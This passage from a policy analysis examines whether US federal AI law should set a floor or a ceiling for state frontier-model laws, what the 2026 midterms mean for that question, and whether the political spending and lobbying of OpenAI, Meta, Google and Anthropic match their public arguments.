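| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze | Blocked for three years | Blocked for three years | Probably kept | Probably blocked for three years |
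| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ceiling on three subjects | Blocked | Blocked | Kept | Probably kept |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Floor | Kept where stricter | Kept if stricter | Kept | Kept |

A federal law that leaves more protective state laws in place needs a way to decide which laws those are. A state might require reports from more companies than Congress does but give them longer to file. If a court judged the state law as a whole, it would have to weigh those differences, and companies wouldn't know the answer until it ruled. Federal health-privacy rules, which leave stricter state laws in place, handle this by comparing one provision at a time against a list of criteria. With a similar list, the state's wider coverage would survive but its longer deadline would not, so developers would face a mix of state and federal rules but could predict which ones applied.

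A federal floor doesn't give the industry the uniformity it has asked for since 2024, because Illinois could keep its audits and another state could add stricter requirements. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Schruers said that the real question was whether the country had a harmonized approach, and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, replied in effect that Congress could harmonize the laws by matching the strongest state protections, and that ordinary conflict preemption would deal with direct contradictions between state and federal law.

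Butler's argument is stronger on present evidence. Schruers's best example of a contradiction was that some states require age verification while restricting the personal data needed to do it. This is a real difficulty for companies, but it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the July ceiling would not resolve it because Section 9(c) preserves state rules on age verification. Existing state laws on frontier models don't conflict, so a ceiling there would mainly remove stricter rules.

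The argument for a ceiling is stronger in the long run, because a floor would do little to stop states from adopting conflicting operating rules. But under a ceiling, Congress has to correct every mistake that the federal office can't correct by rule. SB 53's definition of an incident proved too narrow within seven months of taking effect. California can amend it next year, but if Congress had enacted the same definition as a ceiling, every state would have had to wait for Congress to amend it.

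### The governors and Fiefia

On 22 November, the National Governors Association called for a national framework that preserves states' authority to protect consumers, workers and children. Under its proposal, the federal government would oversee risks of national and international scope, and states would govern the use of AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

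The governors' division is close to what Kwon had asked for in 2024, and it fits the July bill at least as well as it fits Trahan's rewrite. It is in some tension with the laws on catastrophic risk that Newsom, Hochul and Illinois's JB Pritzker signed. Supporting the division is compatible with signing those laws if governors think states should act only until Congress does, but the two are much harder to reconcile if a governor wants to keep a stricter frontier law afterward.

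Fiefia proposed a similar division at the December panel, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states keeping subjects such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. His own bill dealt largely with catastrophic risk, which he justified by saying that Congress had not acted. He also criticized the three-year provision in the June draft, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection applies with more force to the July bill, whose bar has no end date.

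### After the midterms

In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a package combining it with other parts of the June draft. The House Science Committee had approved some of those parts in July, but none had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

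The November elections made that schedule much less likely to succeed. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. A Democrat who prefers a federal floor for state laws has little reason to accept a ceiling in December, when the party will control both chambers in January.

The annual defense bill is the only obvious way to pass preemption before then, because Congress passes one every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. Lau and colleagues describe lawmakers circulating AI provisions for this year's bill, but those provisions concern chip exports to China. A scandal over the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had given them support in both parties. Leaders negotiate the final text in private, so they could add a preemption clause late, but it would need Democratic votes in a Senate that rejected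 the moratorium 99 to 1.

In the new Congress, a floor could probably pass the House. In the Senate, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach the usual 60 votes. They would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which would leave Democrats 31 short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Axios reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, and a floor would impose such requirements while leaving in place stronger state laws, which Trump has tried to remove.

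A compromise might set a federal minimum that states could exceed except on listed subjects, such as tests that need classified information. Or it might keep the July ceiling but delay it until the federal rules were in effect and let it expire unless Congress renewed it. Either would give developers more uniformity than they have now, and neither would require a state to give up a working law for a promise of federal rules. Industry groups that opposed the June draft would probably now accept something close to it.

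States are likely to move first. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so Trahan will have to introduce her rewrite as a new bill. Fiefia's bill died in the Utah Senate, and he plans to reintroduce it that winter as a member of that chamber.

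## Whether the companies' conduct matches their arguments

AI companies, their executives and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, and outsiders can compare that spending with what the companies said about state and federal law. Critics of OpenAI, Meta and Google suspect that these companies called for a federal law because they expected Congress not to pass one. Critics of Anthropic, and since 2026 critics of OpenAI as well, suspect that these companies want rules their rivals would struggle to meet.

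### The charge of avoiding any rule

Kwon asked California in August 2024 to leave frontier models to the federal government, and more than two years later Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Someone who foresaw that could have made Kwon's argument just to avoid regulation. Some OpenAI staff made a similar criticism of a political donation by the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling it an attempt by its leadership to block AI regulation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

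OpenAI's conduct in 2025 fits the charge fairly well. In March, Lehane asked for preemption in exchange for a voluntary partnership. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz both supported the ten-year moratorium. The moratorium would probably have made a federal standard less likely, because companies that no longer feared fifty state laws would have had little reason to press Congress for a national one. Meta reportedly wanted the moratorium too. The evidence against Google is weaker, because it paired its request for preemption with a fairly detailed plan for voluntary federal testing.

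By 2026 the charge fits OpenAI less well. That spring it still supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. After its employees objected, it dropped its support and endorsed SB 315. Lehane explained the wider strategy to Bordelon (2026) in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. He said that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate regardless of what OpenAI did, and that the question was "what kind" of rules they would choose.

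Bordelon described the resulting laws as more permissive than safety advocates wanted, with little new liability. Lehane had modeled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which privacy advocates considered giveaways because people couldn't sue under them. He answered that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time. OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit and its September call for mandatory national rules are good evidence that he meant it.

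OpenAI's treatment of a critic suggests the opposite. Bordelon reported that the company subpoenaed Calvin in 2025 over his work on SB 53. Kwon defended the subpoena at the time as part of OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk, because Calvin's organization had taken Musk's side in court.

### The charge of burdening rivals

Libertarians made this charge against Anthropic as soon as Amodei published his essay on the moratorium. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that he was asking for rules that would leave Anthropic with less competition. The magazine quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who said the leading state proposals went well beyond the transparency Amodei described and included audits, liability and even criminal penalties. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of a "regulatory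 capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry or company bends regulation to its own benefit.

Anthropic replied in February that effective rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models (Anthropic, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), Amodei and the company also insist that their concern about safety is sincere.

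The laws Anthropic supported mostly back up its reply to the charge that it is trying to shut out competitors, because they largely spare small companies. Anthropic also asked California to weaken SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, which a company with that aim would be unlikely to do. The charge is more plausible for large rivals, because a law that requires what Anthropic already does costs Anthropic less than a competitor that has to start from nothing. Anthropic also lobbies for tighter chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which could help national security but would also protect its sales from Chinese competitors.

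OpenAI faced the same charge in August 2026, when it asked California to make developers monitor models during training. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, who warned that the costs could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had said that its own stronger safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which a smaller developer could find hard to bear. In its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI had written that large firms can absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot".

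Kimura's criticism is more credible because his firm specializes in AI control systems and might gain customers from stricter rules. He also accepted that the rules might be necessary even if his criticism was right. His objection depends on the new duties eventually reaching smaller developers. If California applied them only to developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, OpenAI's request would mostly affect other large companies.

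### Company money and personal money

Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Some work alongside nonprofits that can keep their donors secret. Press reports often describe a group as backed by OpenAI or Anthropic when the money came from an executive, or when the company had restricted how the money could be used.

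| Giver | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | Firm's and personal | Leading the Future | About $100 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| OpenAI | Company's | No super PAC, by its own account | None |
| Meta | Company's | Two committees for state races | $65 million, with $25 million later refunded |
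| Google | Company's | California Leads, which Meta also funds | Part of the $17 million the group spent |
| Anthropic | Company's | Public First Action, for uses other than elections | $40 million |
| Dario Amodei | Personal | A super PAC that favors AI regulation | $1 million |

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, gave a national-security reason for it, writing that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", Fortune reported. That year the super PAC and an allied nonprofit, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Transformer. Transformer also cited reporting by the journalist Taylor Lorenz that a campaign linked to Leading the Future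 had paid influencers to spread anti-China messages.

The group's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him before the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the US House, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He lost, even though Public First, the opposing network, spent $15 million supporting him.

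The ads against Bores described in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) tied him to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted former head of a cryptocurrency exchange, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to support Bores in 2022. One ad asked whether Bores should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". None of them argued for leaving AI to Congress. Transformer reported that Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act even though it had spent millions against Bores, the law's sponsor. It's hard to find a principle about state law that explains both decisions. Transformer suggested that the group was trying to satisfy both OpenAI, which now supported some state laws, and Andreessen Horowitz, which had long argued against them.

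OpenAI's influence over Leading the Future is disputed. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor could see into its operations. But Lehane had advised on setting up the group. A month before OpenAI's statement, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer by text that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". Leading the Future's spokesman said that neither the super PAC nor its affiliates had ever received OpenAI money, and OpenAI denied giving anything to Build American AI. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, called OpenAI's account of its role "outright lies".

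Leamer's message is evidence, but he may have been loosely describing Brockman's gift to the super PAC that funds his nonprofit. Outsiders can't tell because Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors. Most of the disclosed money came from elsewhere. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that all $25 million the super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Brockmans had been due to give a second $25 million that year, but Stan reported that in June Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to, and that the group had become "so much of a distraction".

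Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the totals. Many of those candidates held safe seats, so their wins are weak evidence of what the spending achieved. The group also spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won Florida's race for governor but came out in favor of state AI regulations that its funders oppose. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quoted a Republican lobbyist who said that the message "beat China" had not resonated where it most needed to.

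### Meta's and Google's money in state races

Freeman (2026) reported in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* that Meta gave company money to two committees: $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which can work in several states, and $20 million to one for California. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist who helps run the first committee, told reporters that the country needs state legislators who will not cede its technological future "to global adversaries" (Quartz, 2025).

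State legislators can't write a national framework, so a company that mainly wanted Congress to act would have more reason to spend on congressional races. A company that wanted fewer state laws would spend on state races, as Meta did. Both aims fit Meta's stated worry about fragmented rules, but its spending directly served only the aim of fewer state laws.

Meta then cut back, with the two committees refunding it $25 million in July and August 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). A spokesperson said only that these were "adjustments". The California committee spent $2.6 million on five Democratic candidates for the legislature, three of whom will be new members.

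Google's political spending is harder to connect to AI safety. Google and Meta provided most of the funds for California Leads, which spent $17 million, largely on moderate Democrats running against more left-wing ones. The Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026) described one target, the labor leader Ada Briceño, who lost an Assembly primary after interest groups spent $9.2 million opposing her and supporting her opponent. Most of that came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. California Leads stresses that it does not advocate for any particular issue. These companies have many other interests in Sacramento, including labor law and taxes, so they could have spent this money for reasons unrelated to SB 53.

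### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action on 12 February 2026 and another $20 million on 21 July. The nonprofit is part of the Public First network, which includes three super PACs. In July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. The February announcement had not mentioned this limit, and many reports, including Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, presented the first gift as electoral money. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic disclosed the restriction only in April, when a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

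For two months, a company that campaigns for transparency did not correct a misunderstanding that made its allies look stronger. The restriction also matters less than it seems. Such nonprofits usually have to keep political activity below half of their spending, so every restricted dollar spent on public education lets the nonprofit spend nearly a dollar of someone else's money on elections. The line between public education and political activity is also blurry. Public First Action ran an ad saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" without asking viewers to vote for him.

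Amodei did make a personal gift toward elections, giving $1 million to a super PAC, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Several Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. These sums are small compared with the $63 million that Public First says it spent on the midterms, and the public record does not account for much of the rest.

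Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten won, including Wiener. A committee supporting him received $3 million from the network, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. From January he will be able to vote on any federal bill that would displace SB 53.

Anthropic's conduct was least consistent on preemption. In February it said Public First Action's priorities included opposing preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Its leaked October draft did not meet that condition. Even allowing for negotiation, states have reason to read the final text before relying on Anthropic's support.

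### How much weight a company's word deserves

A company's motive doesn't make its argument wrong. Outsiders can read the three state laws to see whether they conflict, and can test Chinese models against American ones.

Outsiders have trouble checking what a rule costs a company, because the company keeps the accounts. In August 2024 Kwon called SB 1047 a drag on innovation and Amodei called its cost manageable, but neither gave figures. Each claim also fits the motive critics attribute to the man who made it, since a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to exaggerate the cost, and one that wants to burden its rivals has a reason to understate it.

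OpenAI's record is a reason to discount its cost claims further. A year after Kwon's warning, it told Newsom that large firms could absorb the costs of compliance. Its view of the burden had changed along with its strategy, though the two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because SB 1047 demanded more than the rules under discussion in 2025. OpenAI's 2026 statement that safeguards during training had caused great cost and delay is more believable, because the company was asking the state to require such safeguards. That statement could still help OpenAI if the same cost burdened its competitors more.

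SB 53 has been in effect for eleven months, so the large developers know roughly what they have spent on compliance. None appears to have published the figure. California's legislature could ask for it during the yearly review the law requires.
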